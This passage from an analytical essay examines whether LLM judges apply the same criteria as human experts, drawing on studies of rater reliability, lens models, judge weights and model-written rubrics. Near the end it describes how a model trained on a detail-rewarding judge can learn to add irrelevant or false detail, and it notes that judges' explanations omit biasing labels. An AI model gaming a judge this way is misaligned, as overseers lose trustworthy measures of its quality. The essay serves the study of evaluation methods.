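Harm is a harder case for the reply. The psychiatrists' reliability was 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and 0.16 for its likelihood, both lower than for active listening. Their scores also differed more on answers about suicide and self-harm than on answers about ADHD. This gap was unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small, about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

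Reliability, like kappa, drops when the answers barely differ, which may partly explain why it was low for harm. Psychiatrist C's average was above 4.7 out of 5 on both harm criteria. The paper describes 5 as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another, but either way C's scores were bunched at one end of the scale. The psychiatrists might still agree about an answer that encouraged suicide, but these answers, most of them from strong 2025 models, may have included few that were so clearly harmful.

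Experts probably agree more about facts when they can check them against a text. SummEval's experts had the article, but the psychiatrists had to rely on their own knowledge of the clinical evidence, and their reliability for correctness was only 0.20. To judge harm, they also had to imagine who would read the answer and what that person would do. Psychiatrist B pointed out that two raters may imagine different patients.

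### What data would settle the question

Narayanan checked 13 datasets that researchers use to validate judges and found that only SummEval has the data needed to compare two panels item by item. Many of the others have only one pool of raters or don't have different pools rate the same items. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 keep only the ratings from the three annotators, out of as many as five, who agree most, which makes the raters look more reliable than they are. Szymanski and colleagues' comparison of experts with lay users comes close to a suitable design but had only 25 pairs per field.

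In a better dataset, several named panels, such as hospital physicians, family doctors, nurses and patients, would rate the same few hundred answers by the same procedure. Two of the panels should come from the same profession but have different training or workplaces. If those two panels apply the same standard, and each has a reliability of 0.71, their average scores should correlate at about 0.71. A much lower correlation would show that naming the profession isn't enough to identify a standard.

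Each expert should also rate some answers again after a few months, which the psychiatrists didn't do. Experts have stable personal standards if they agree with their own earlier scores much more than with their colleagues' scores. If they agree with themselves no more than with each other, most of their disagreement is noise.

The experts should record their reasons and every score they would accept before seeing anyone else's scores. Jafari and colleagues also recommend that experts state their general approach before they start, so that evaluators can report ratings separately for each approach. The experts could then read each other's reasons and score the answers again. An expert who lowers a score after a colleague points out a missed error shared the colleague's criterion but misapplied it, while one who accepts the point and keeps the score gives that criterion less weight than the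 colleague does.

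## Whether agreement in scores shows agreement in criteria

Few evaluators can afford to collect experts' reasons in that much detail. Most have only two sets of scores, and when the sets match, it is tempting to conclude that the judge looks for what the experts look for. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The judge's scores match the experts' scores.
2. Shared criteria are the best explanation of the match.
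3. So the judge probably shares the experts' criteria.

Evaluators can show that a language model's scores match an expert's on some tasks, but showing that shared criteria explain the match is much harder, because good work tends to be good in several ways at once. People who know a subject usually get more facts right, go into more detail and explain it more clearly. A judge that scores only one of these properties will therefore often agree with an expert who scores another.

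### Agreement without a shared criterion

Suppose an expert scores answers only on accuracy and a judge scores them only on detail. If accuracy and detail correlate at 0.7, the scores will too, even though the raters share no criterion. If both properties are normally distributed, the raters will also choose the same answer in about 75% of random pairs. The dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study agreed with one another at about that rate.

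Suppose an expert scores answers for accuracy and a judge scores them for detail. Their scores will agree if the more accurate answers also tend to be more detailed. But if a new chatbot's answers are just as likely to be detailed when the facts are wrong, the correlation between the scores falls to zero, and the expert and the judge choose the same answer only half the time. They never agree on pairs in which the less accurate answer is the more detailed one, which is why some researchers test judges on pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface.

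A very close match is still informative. A judge that looks only at detail can't correlate with this expert above 0.7 on the original answers. A correlation of 0.96, like the one in the server-security benchmark, would therefore rule out such a judge, but a correlation of 0.59 wouldn't.

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays by American school students from 1 to 6. The best model, GLM-5.2, had a weighted kappa of 0.604 with the human scores. A formula that used only word count reached 0.688, with the cut-offs between scores set using 100 human-scored essays. Those essays gave the formula an advantage, but the average of the three best models reached only 0.621 when its cut-offs were set the same way.

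Human raters agree with one another at 0.745 on these essays. The word count comes fairly close to that without applying any of their criteria, because students with more to say tend to write more. Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) did better, at 0.748, but on only 50 essays, and the interval of 0.59 to 0.85 is too wide to show that it is better than the word count.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an even cruder rule, which predicts an answer's rating only from whether a Reddit user or ChatGPT wrote it. On one of the paper's datasets, which had human ratings of answers to questions from Reddit, the rule predicted 68.1% of the ratings exactly. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (all run in September 2026) were given the full answers and did not do significantly better.

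Human readers can also agree on total scores while applying different criteria. In a study by Park and Han (2026), *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 essays on 16 criteria. The reliability of their average total was 0.82, but reliability was only 0.41 for creativity of content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. Language models had written 24 of the essays, and every reader gave all 24 full marks for spelling and related conventions. The readers could therefore agree on much of what separated these essays from the student-written ones while disagreeing about creativity.

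### The lens model

Psychologists use the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik, to separate agreement from its causes. The model describes a judgement as a weighted sum of cues, which are properties that a rater can observe. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist who estimates the height of a skyscraper from the number of floors and the height of nearby buildings.

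Most lens model studies compare judgements with the truth. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) describes one in which pathologists' ratings of the severity of Hodgkin's disease, made from biopsy slides, did not correlate with how long the patients lived. The meta-analysis also includes comparisons between raters, such as one in which 13 physicians' ratings of the severity of heart failure correlated at 0.62 with those of another physician. Researchers can compare an LLM judge with an expert in the same way.

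The researcher measures the cues in each answer, then fits one regression to the expert's scores and another to the judge's. The correlation between the two sets of scores is:

r = G × Rₑ × Rⱼ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²) × (1 − Rⱼ²))

- Rₑ is the correlation between the expert's scores and the scores that the expert's regression predicts. It is high if a fixed weighting of the cues describes the expert well.
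- Rⱼ is the same figure for the judge.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the scores that the regressions fail to predict. It is high if both raters respond to something the researcher didn't measure, or combine the cues in the same non-linear way. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, it has averaged only 0.08 in past research.

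The expert who scores accuracy and the judge who scores detail might not be perfectly consistent, with Rₑ and Rⱼ both at 0.9. Accuracy and detail correlate at 0.7, so G is 0.7. With C at 0.08, r is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.19, or about 0.58, close to GPT-6 Astra's correlation of 0.59 with experts on research ideas. On answers where accuracy and detail are unrelated, G is 0 and r drops to about 0.02.

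G does not measure shared criteria, since here it is 0.7 and the raters share none. *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* points out that the equation doesn't include the weights of individual cues. To find out whether two raters share criteria, a researcher has to compare those weights. This works best on answers in which the cues vary independently, because when two cues are closely correlated, it is hard to tell from a regression which one a rater is using.

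The model also assumes that raters add cues up. Scholten and colleagues discuss the objection that people often don't, and may decide on a single good cue and ignore the rest. A physician who fails an answer for one unsafe sentence isn't adding up cues, so a linear regression would describe the physician's judgments badly, and the estimated weights would mean little.

### Estimates of judges' weights

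The largest study of how judges weigh different qualities of an answer is *JudgeProfile*, by Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026). They had 21 models choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs and, in separate calls, compare the same answers on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. They then used regression to estimate how much each attribute counted in a judge's overall choices.

The judges mostly agreed about the answers' attributes. Even judges that disagreed about which answer was better agreed on 86% of attribute comparisons, excluding two models that were very sensitive to the order of the answers. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, but all 19 rated the same plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent judgment on insight rated the other plan more insightful.

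The weights that judges gave to the criteria differed more. The average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.61, while each judge's weights hardly changed from one half of the data to the other. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. When two judges chose different answers, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, so some of their disagreement was about the facts and not just the weights.

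Cao and colleagues also estimated the attribute weights that best predicted the reference labels in each dataset, then put the six most important attributes into a rubric. With the rubric, Qwen3.5-4B chose the labelled answer more often, but its own attribute weights moved further from those that best predicted the labels. This result comes from one small model, and the labels came from a mixture of people, models and benchmark rules, not from experts. It still shows that a prompt can raise agreement without bringing the judge's criteria closer to the target.

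In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) found a much closer link between agreement in verdicts and agreement in weights. Ten models decided 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases on the right to a fair trial, each described by 45 yes-or-no features. Weller and Barkett estimated the weight of each feature in the court's decisions and in each model's. They compared the two sets of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the sets are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Across models and prompts, it correlated at 0.85 with how often the model reached the court's verdict.

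Matching verdicts were therefore good evidence of matching weights in this task. The models could also learn the weights from the prompt. Describing the features the court relied on most raised the similarity for GPT-5.4-nano to about 0.70. In a second task, on bank loans, accuracy was almost no guide to a model's policy. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, yet they matched the bank's records in 52.5% and 48.3% of cases, respectively. Both match rates are close to chance, so this result is a reason for caution about weak agreement but provides little evidence about strong agreement.

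Neither study had experts grade open-ended text. A much more direct test of the argument would estimate how much weight physicians and an LLM judge give each criterion when grading the same medical answers.

### What judges respond to

Several findings suggest that judges and human raters understand a criterion differently, even when the prompt names it. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues in which models often relied on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and confused separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. Researchers also define the same criterion differently. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that had judges score fluency on SummEval. One gave its own definition, one used the original definition but added a misleading reference to "disfluency", and one gave no definition.

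*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) compared human scores with those of six GPT and Llama models on more than 5,000 student essays. On the two sets with two human raters, weighted kappa was 0.72 between the humans and no higher than about 0.30 between any model and the humans. The models gave higher scores than the humans did to short, thin essays that addressed the question, and lower scores to long, well-developed essays with small mistakes in spelling or grammar.

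This apparent difference in criteria could arise simply because the models also avoided very high and very low scores. A rater with that habit will overrate the worst essays, which tend to be short, and underrate the best, which tend to be long, whatever criteria it applies. Nearly all the best essays contained small mistakes, so underrating them could look like strictness about spelling. Mathew and colleagues acknowledge that existing datasets can't show whether human raters forgive such mistakes in a well-argued essay. Researchers could test this by adding spelling mistakes to good essays and checking whether human raters, models or both lower their scores.

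Random error could explain why the models' essay scores in Rangel and Davalos's study correlated less with length than the human scores did, even if the models gave length no less weight. Human scores correlated with length at 0.73, and the median model's scores at 0.42. But the median model's scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.53. If they were just the human scores plus random error, they would correlate with length at 0.53 × 0.73, or 0.39, which is close to the actual 0.42.

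The models' agreement with one another is better evidence of a difference in criteria. The median weighted kappa between models was 0.53. If their errors had been random and independent, agreement between two typical models would have been under 0.4, even allowing for inconsistency in the human scores. The models therefore probably responded to something in the essays that the human raters didn't reward. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern, with judges agreeing more with each other than with the human labels on all seven datasets with graded scores. They caution that noisy labels or a shared tendency to score low could also produce this pattern.

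*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six open-weight judges with clinical experts on German hospital documents. The judges scored summaries of reports and nursing notes, picked the better of two discharge summaries, and looked for errors in letters to patients. Replacing the experts with a well-performing judge chosen for each format would have changed 57.2% of the scores and the winner in 41.7% of the pairs, and left about 10% of the serious errors undetected.

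On the report summaries, the chosen judge, gpt-oss-120b (2025), scored succinctness 1.31 points and accuracy 0.66 points higher than the experts did, but thoroughness 0.48 points lower. Pakull and colleagues call these differences an inversion of clinical priorities. They could also mean that the judge applied the experts' criteria with different standards.

Adding written rules for each criterion to the instructions made all six models' scores less accurate, while adding worked examples helped most of them. Pakull and colleagues suggest that the rules conflicted with the meaning a model already attaches to words such as "thorough", and that examples refine that meaning. This explanation fits the findings of Hu and colleagues. However, the rules may have been hard to apply, and they did help four of the six models find errors in letters.

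No combination of judge and prompt did well in all three formats. A judge that shared the experts' criteria should apply them whether it scores one text or compares two. However, each format used different documents, which may explain some of the variation.

### Criteria that a score doesn't express

A judge model can also represent a criterion that its scores don't reflect. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 (2025) and Qwen 3.5 (2026) while the models scored the SummEval summaries. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each criterion, they kept the 42 to 87 features that were active mainly on summaries the experts had rated well or mainly on those they had rated badly.

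They then trained a probe, a small statistical model that predicts the experts' rating from those features. It learned from 1,280 summaries, and they tested it on the other 320. Agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was as follows:

| Criterion | Gemma 3's score | Probe on Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5's score | Probe on Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
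| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probe did better than the judge's own score in seven of the eight cases, though the small gains on relevance could be due to chance. The models also seemed to represent the criteria differently internally. When Haldar and colleagues selected features on two halves of the data, the lists for the same criterion overlapped by more than 80%, but the lists for different criteria overlapped by 62% in Gemma and 40% in Qwen.

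Haldar and colleagues' fluency rubric asked for no formatting problems, and every SummEval summary is in lower case. The judges may have given lower fluency scores for this, while the experts ignored it. Such an offset lowers alpha sharply, so a judge could have a negative alpha even if it ranked the summaries sensibly. An offset doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because a probe trained on the judge's own output still did worse than the one trained on its features.

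These results also weaken the inference from disagreement in scores to disagreement in criteria. A judge whose scores differ from the experts' may still represent what the experts look for, and a different prompt or a little calibration might make its scores reflect that. But the probe learned from over a thousand expert ratings and the judge from none, so the probe may have combined general information about the text in a way that the model never does. Haldar and colleagues say they haven't shown that the judges use these features when they score. The available descriptions of Gemma's features refer to things like numbers and code, and none resembles a criterion for summaries.

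### Whether written reasons reveal the criteria

An evaluator can also ask the judge to explain its score. In Mathew and colleagues' study, the explanations fitted the scores well, with mostly criticism for low-scoring essays and mostly praise for high-scoring ones. But a model that writes a score and an explanation together can make them consistent regardless of what led to the score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a related problem: when a judge scores several criteria in one call, a common impression affects all the scores. Using a separate call for each criterion halved the effect.

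A better test is to change something irrelevant and see whether the judge's explanation mentions it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) added labels to answers that GPT-4o (2024) and a Gemini model were comparing. Both favoured answers labelled as new over ones labelled as old, and answers labelled as written by a human over ones labelled as written by a language model. None of their explanations mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extended the test to more judges, most of them from 2024 or 2025. They occasionally acknowledged a label on factual questions but hardly ever on creative writing, where the labels changed verdicts most.

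Newer judges still respond to irrelevant changes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests for this on five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The median judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. The tests measured verdicts, so they don't show whether newer judges' explanations are more likely to mention what influenced those verdicts.

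An explanation that leaves out one influence may still be right about the others. If a judge writes that it lowered a score because the answer gave no dose, an evaluator can add the dose and have the judge score the answer again. If the score rises, and doesn't rise when the evaluator instead adds an irrelevant sentence of the same length, the explanation was probably true. Experts' explanations deserve similar checks, because people can also be wrong about what swayed them. The reasons dietitians and psychologists gave for their choices are good evidence of what they consider important, but weaker evidence of how much each consideration counted.

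### When matching verdicts are enough

An exam board that needs reliable marks may not care how a judge arrives at them. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that language models could mark Estonia's national essay exams about as accurately and consistently as human raters. Exam boards don't usually check whether two human examiners gave the same mark for the same reasons, so it can seem unfair to require a model's reasons to match an examiner's.

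A scoring method can agree with human raters even on somewhat different work without applying their criteria. Rangel and Davalos combined essay length with the average score from their three best models in a formula fitted to six essay questions. On a seventh question, which was not used in the fitting, the formula's weighted kappa with human scores averaged 0.74, about the same as between human raters. Length is a poor criterion for judging an essay, but it still predicted the scores because the students, the type of essay and the raters' standards stayed much the same.

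Larger changes put agreement at greater risk. The title of another study sums up its finding: *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model, prompt and institution* (2026). In *LLM Judges as Raters*, upgrading the judge within the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring the same 20 essays at intervals caught four of the five shifts, and this precaution takes little effort for anyone who relies on past agreement. It wouldn't reveal a change in the work being marked, however, and an evaluator would need new expert scores to detect that.

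The reply is weakest when someone produces work to please the judge. According to the University of Georgia's *AI may speed up the grading process for teachers* (2025), the language model Mixtral often treated keywords in school science answers as evidence that the student understood the topic. This can work as long as students who use the right words usually understand the topic, but once students learn that the words are enough, they can earn the marks without understanding it.

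Training a model on a judge's scores has the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose a developer uses the judge that scores only detail. Choosing the most detailed of many existing answers would improve accuracy about 70% as much as choosing the most accurate one, because detail and accuracy correlate at 0.7. But training changes how the model writes, and adding detail is often easier than getting more facts right. The model can learn to add irrelevant or false detail, and the judge's scores will keep rising while accuracy stays the same or falls. Developers can't detect this from the 0.7 correlation, which was measured on answers written before training. Experts would have to score new answers as training goes on.

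## Whether a model can write the criteria itself

A developer can stop a judge from rewarding mere detail by giving it better criteria. In most of the studies that support LLM judges, experts chose the criteria, and the judges then applied them well. A developer without access to physicians or lawyers might ask the model to write the criteria instead.

Choosing a criterion can take much more knowledge than applying it, as the tax example from *PRBench* showed, but researchers can test the two skills separately. To test how well a judge chooses criteria, they can have it grade the same answers with its own rubric and then with a person's, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the criteria. To test how well it applies them, they can compare its grades with a person's when both use the same rubric.

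### Swapping the rubric and keeping the judge

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets in which people had marked the better answer. The tasks covered chat, coding, science and maths, instruction following and safety. They kept only pairs likely to mislead a judge. In some, the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. Others had instructions with several requirements, some of them unstated, or had led judge models to make at least two reasoning errors.

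Nine annotators, a mix of practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields, wrote the human rubrics. Two annotators worked independently on each task and saw only the instruction, not the answers. A senior reviewer then merged their lists and kept the items they agreed on. Most rubrics had four to six yes-or-no items.

When the judges wrote their own rubrics, they also worked from the instruction alone. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which tells the model to identify what the task requires, sketch what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, and then write four to seven questions a judge can check.

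The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the answer that people had preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (2025) | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
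| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus (2026) | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |

Zhang and colleagues report a 27-point gap between human and model rubrics, and the average over these seven judges is 26. The judges' own rubrics helped much less, adding 19 points for DeepSeek V3.2 but only between 1.6 and 6.5 for the others.

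The pairs were chosen because their surface features are misleading, so these figures don't represent ordinary work. This selection would also explain why two of the judges scored below 50%, the rate expected from chance, without a rubric. On ordinary pairs, the judges would probably do better in all three conditions, and the gap would probably be smaller because many pairs are easy enough to judge without a good rubric. The selection may also have put the models at a greater disadvantage than the annotators, since the team picked some pairs because judge models had made mistakes on them.

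A smaller experiment in the same paper is better evidence that the criteria are the main problem. Two people with experience of evaluating language models judged 100 of the pairs, using human rubrics and then rubrics written by Gemini. Their accuracy and Gemini's were as follows:

| | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Switching to Gemini's rubric lowered the people's score by 31 points and Gemini's by 29. The people scored only 9 points higher than Gemini when both used the original rubric and 7 points higher when both used Gemini's, and with 100 pairs these differences could be due to chance. So people who could judge these pairs very well did badly when they had to follow Gemini's rubric.

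### What model rubrics leave out

In one task, a user asks for Java code that converts any SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a database with a different query language, and wants it to "handle all the cases". The two rubrics, slightly shortened, were:

| Human rubric | Model rubric |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges that handling all cases is unrealistic | Handles all cases |
| States which queries the code supports and which it excludes | Uses specific libraries, such as JSqlParser |
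| Provides code for the supported queries only | Follows a specific design, such as the visitor pattern |

One answer claimed to handle everything but converted only some queries. The other explained that full conversion wasn't feasible and offered code for a limited set. The second, honest answer scored higher than the first on the human rubric but lower on the model's. The model's rubric had no criterion for whether the user's request made sense, because the model had treated the request as a specification.

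Another example is more debatable. A user asks "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. Under the human rubric, a good answer asks for the rate and doesn't calculate anything from a guess. Under the model's rubric, which covers the arithmetic, an answer that assumes 3% and gives a figure scores better. Many users might prefer a rough figure with a stated assumption to a question, so some of the gap may reflect the annotators' preferences rather than something any expert would have noticed.

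*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by whether their criteria come from the task, from the answers under review, or from outside knowledge such as professional standards. Criteria from the task include users' unstated expectations. The *RubricBench* results suggest that models are fairly good at writing down stated requirements and much worse at writing other criteria. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, human rubrics improved accuracy by 11 points on instruction following, where the prompt states most of what matters, and by 66 points on safety. With DeepSeek V3.2, the gains were 8 and 64 points.

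The safety result is surprising because many models would refuse the same requests if a user made them. In one case, a user asked for a fetishistic story about a real singer. The human rubric required a refusal, but the model's rubric checked whether the story included the requested details. The model probably had the relevant knowledge, but it seems to have turned the request into a checklist without considering whether anyone should fulfil it.

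Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated rubrics with the human ones item by item. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human items. The method that recovered the most started from general criteria that people had chosen. Between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched nothing in the human rubric, and the paper calls these hallucinations.

That term is too strong. When Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) rated samples of items, it put 18% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements. Many of the unmatched items were therefore probably reasonable but different from the ones the annotators chose. The matching was also strict and rejected items much broader than their human counterparts. Two annotators had independently drafted each human rubric, so comparing their original drafts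 would show how much mismatch is normal between people.

### More computation and newer models

More computation didn't help the models write better criteria. With 32 sampled rubrics per task instead of 4, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Letting the models revise their rubrics made almost no difference either. By contrast, two items drawn at random from the human rubric raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy to 75.4%, and up to eight items raised it to 85.3%.

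Newer models didn't clearly narrow the gap in this test. GPT-5.1 was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini in every condition, but it gained slightly more from human rubrics. Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest gap, partly because its own rubrics were the best of the seven and partly because it used the human rubrics slightly less well than Gemini 3 Flash did.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence about later models. They removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from high-quality research papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol (both 2026) write replacements of similar length. When the same two models compared the versions directly, they preferred the replacement to the published section 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the models scored both versions with a model-written rubric for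 that paper, the replacement won every time.

The model-written rubrics strengthened the judges' preference for model text because the rubrics tended to list the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. A model can satisfy such a list by restating material from the whole paper, while the original authors lose points for details they left out on purpose. The experiment assumes that the published section is better, which is plausible for good papers but may not be true of every section.

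### Expert guidance for each task

*RubricBench* mostly covers everyday and technical requests. *DEER*, a benchmark of research reports in 13 fields, is closer to expert work and includes a test of what experts' criteria add. The test used 45 reports written by AI research systems on 15 tasks. Two experts in the subject independently gave each report an overall score from 1 to 5, spending an average of an hour and a half per report.

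Five judges from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2) scored the same reports using four increasingly detailed sets of instructions. The table shows how closely their scores matched the two experts' average.

| Instructions | Correlation with experts | Pairs of reports ranked as the experts ranked them |
|---|---|---|
| Give an overall score | 0.63 | 68% |
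| Score five broad dimensions | 0.66 | 77% |
| Score the items of a fixed, detailed rubric | 0.64 | 76% |
| Use the rubric with expert guidance for the task | 0.73 | 84% |
| One expert compared with the other | 0.81 | 79% |

Experts designed the fixed rubric using 80 published standards for research and professional reports, but it was no more useful than the five broad dimensions. Its items had to suit every subject, from history to physics. One item was whether the introduction presents the topic, the problem and its significance. A judge can check this without learning what a good report on the particular subject would contain.

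The guidance supplies that information. One task was a report on value iteration, an algorithm that finds the best long-run decisions by repeatedly updating its estimates. The guidance for this task has 12 points, which include proving that each update brings any two sets of estimates closer together, giving an example in which the method fails, and explaining that the sign of the rewards doesn't matter as long as they are bounded. The expert who wrote the task also drafted the guidance, and a second expert from the field checked it for omissions and ambiguity.

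Better criteria are only one possible reason the guidance helped. The guidance also contains facts the judge might not know. One of the 12 points gives the formula for how fast the estimates converge, so the judge can check the report's formula against it, as with a reference answer. The prompt also ruled out a high score for any report that did not meet the guidance, which changed how much each fault counted.

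Oddly, though, the guidance didn't help by itself. When the researchers kept it but removed the detailed rubric, the correlation was 0.63, the same as for a plain overall score. Perhaps the judges needed the rubric to apply the guidance systematically, but the estimates are also noisy. The researchers calculated a correlation across the three reports for each task, then averaged over the 15 tasks. With three reports, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a rank correlation from 1 to 0.5.

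The comparison with the experts also makes the judges look closer to expert level than they are, because the researchers compared them with the average of two experts. A third expert like those two should correlate at about 0.85 with that average, compared with 0.73 for the judges. The judges also differed a lot from one another. With the guidance, GPT-5.2 reached 0.81 and Claude Opus 4.1 only 0.63.

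None of the conditions used guidance written by a model, so the results show that task-specific guidance helps, at least alongside a rubric, but not that an expert has to write it. *RubricBench* gives some reason to expect that a model would write worse guidance, but a strong model that could look up the subject might do well on a topic like value iteration, which textbooks cover thoroughly.

### Cheaper sources of expert criteria

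Hiring experts to write new guidance for every question is too expensive, so some researchers reuse what experts have already written. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) does this with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench. For each new question, the system finds the 20 most similar questions and gives their physician-written rubrics to a model, which then writes a rubric for the new question.

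Qwen3-14B (2025) wrote rubrics for 300 test questions. A smaller Qwen3 model scored one answer to each question twice, first with the physicians' rubric and then with the generated one. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 when Qwen3-14B had no examples and 0.55 when it had similar rubrics as examples. With the examples, the share of physicians' criteria that the generated rubrics missed fell from 56% to 41%.

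Similarity explains only part of this gain. When the model reasoned before writing, the correlation was 0.47 with 20 rubrics chosen at random and 0.50 with similar rubrics. It reached 0.55 with similar rubrics only when the researchers turned off the reasoning.

The examples may also have corrected a simple mistake. The paper includes a rubric that the model wrote without examples, for a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. Five of its ten criteria describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency, but carry negative points. The judge adds up the points for every criterion that an answer meets, so an answer that did everything right would earn 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. The mistake was probably common, because the average score with such rubrics was −0.04, compared with 0.37 with the physicians' rubrics. Adding random examples raised the average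 score with the model's rubrics to 0.40.

The similar rubrics made the criteria for this question more specific, adding preparations for transport and monitoring of the mother and baby. But neither generated rubric included the details that depend most on obstetric knowledge. The physicians wanted the answer to explain that if the umbilical cord slips out first, the woman should raise her hips and not push the cord back. They also took off points for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself. A stronger model than Qwen3-14B might have included these details, but the method would still require a large stock of expert rubrics from the same field.

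Li and colleagues tried to learn criteria from experts' writing, which is much easier to find than their rubrics. They started with a prompt that tells a model how to write a rubric for a missing section of a paper. They measured how much higher the published sections scored than a model's versions under the resulting rubrics, and another model revised the prompt after seeing where it had failed. After several rounds, the average score for published sections in five papers not used for training had risen from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average for the model-written sections had fallen from 7.6 to 2.7. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, wrote those sections and the rubrics and did the judging.

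A model can therefore write and apply criteria that favour expert text if it has examples to learn from. But the procedure is designed to find criteria that separate human from model writing, and these may not be criteria for good writing. The instructions specified "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", but a rubric could still widen the gap by penalising harmless habits typical of models. A stricter test would be to have experts rank several human-written sections and check whether the learned rubrics rank them in the same order.

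### Criteria that change during grading

All of these methods produce a rubric before grading starts, but an older study suggests that people often don't know all their criteria by then. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed nine industry practitioners using a tool that suggested criteria for a model's outputs and had them grade some examples. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, some of which depended on the particular outputs they had seen. The researchers call this "criteria drift".

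The same could happen to an expert. A physician who writes a rubric for the warfarin question might not think to penalise the claim that paracetamol has no effect on warfarin until an answer makes it. A rubric fixed in advance, whether by a physician or a model, would then miss a serious error.

How much this matters probably depends on the task. The annotators in *RubricBench* wrote their rubrics without seeing the answers, and people who used those rubrics still chose the better answer 92% of the time. So criteria fixed in advance can be good enough for choosing between two answers to a fairly short request. They are more likely to fall short for long or unusual work, which can go wrong in unforeseen ways. The practitioners in the 2024 study were also deciding what they wanted from a product, whereas a physician starts with professional standards and may have less to discover.

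If a rubric is revised during grading, scores from before and after the change aren't comparable, and a grader who already prefers one answer may add criteria that favour it. *RubricBench* hid the answers from its annotators to prevent such bias. An evaluator can avoid both problems by having experts revise the rubric while they grade a trial batch, then freezing it before anyone grades the answers that count. A model could suggest criteria after reading the trial answers, but an expert would still need to read some of them, because the model may overlook the same faults that it left out of its own rubric.

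## When splitting a judgement into parts helps and when it harms

Once experts have settled the criteria, an evaluator must still decide whether the judge should check them one at a time and how to turn the checks into a verdict. The tests of LeMAJ and DeCE did not show whether separate checks are better. Zhang ran a fairer test, which gave the same information and equally detailed instructions to judges that split a text into single claims and to one that didn't. Splitting helped a lot in some cases and hurt in others, depending on which text the judge split.

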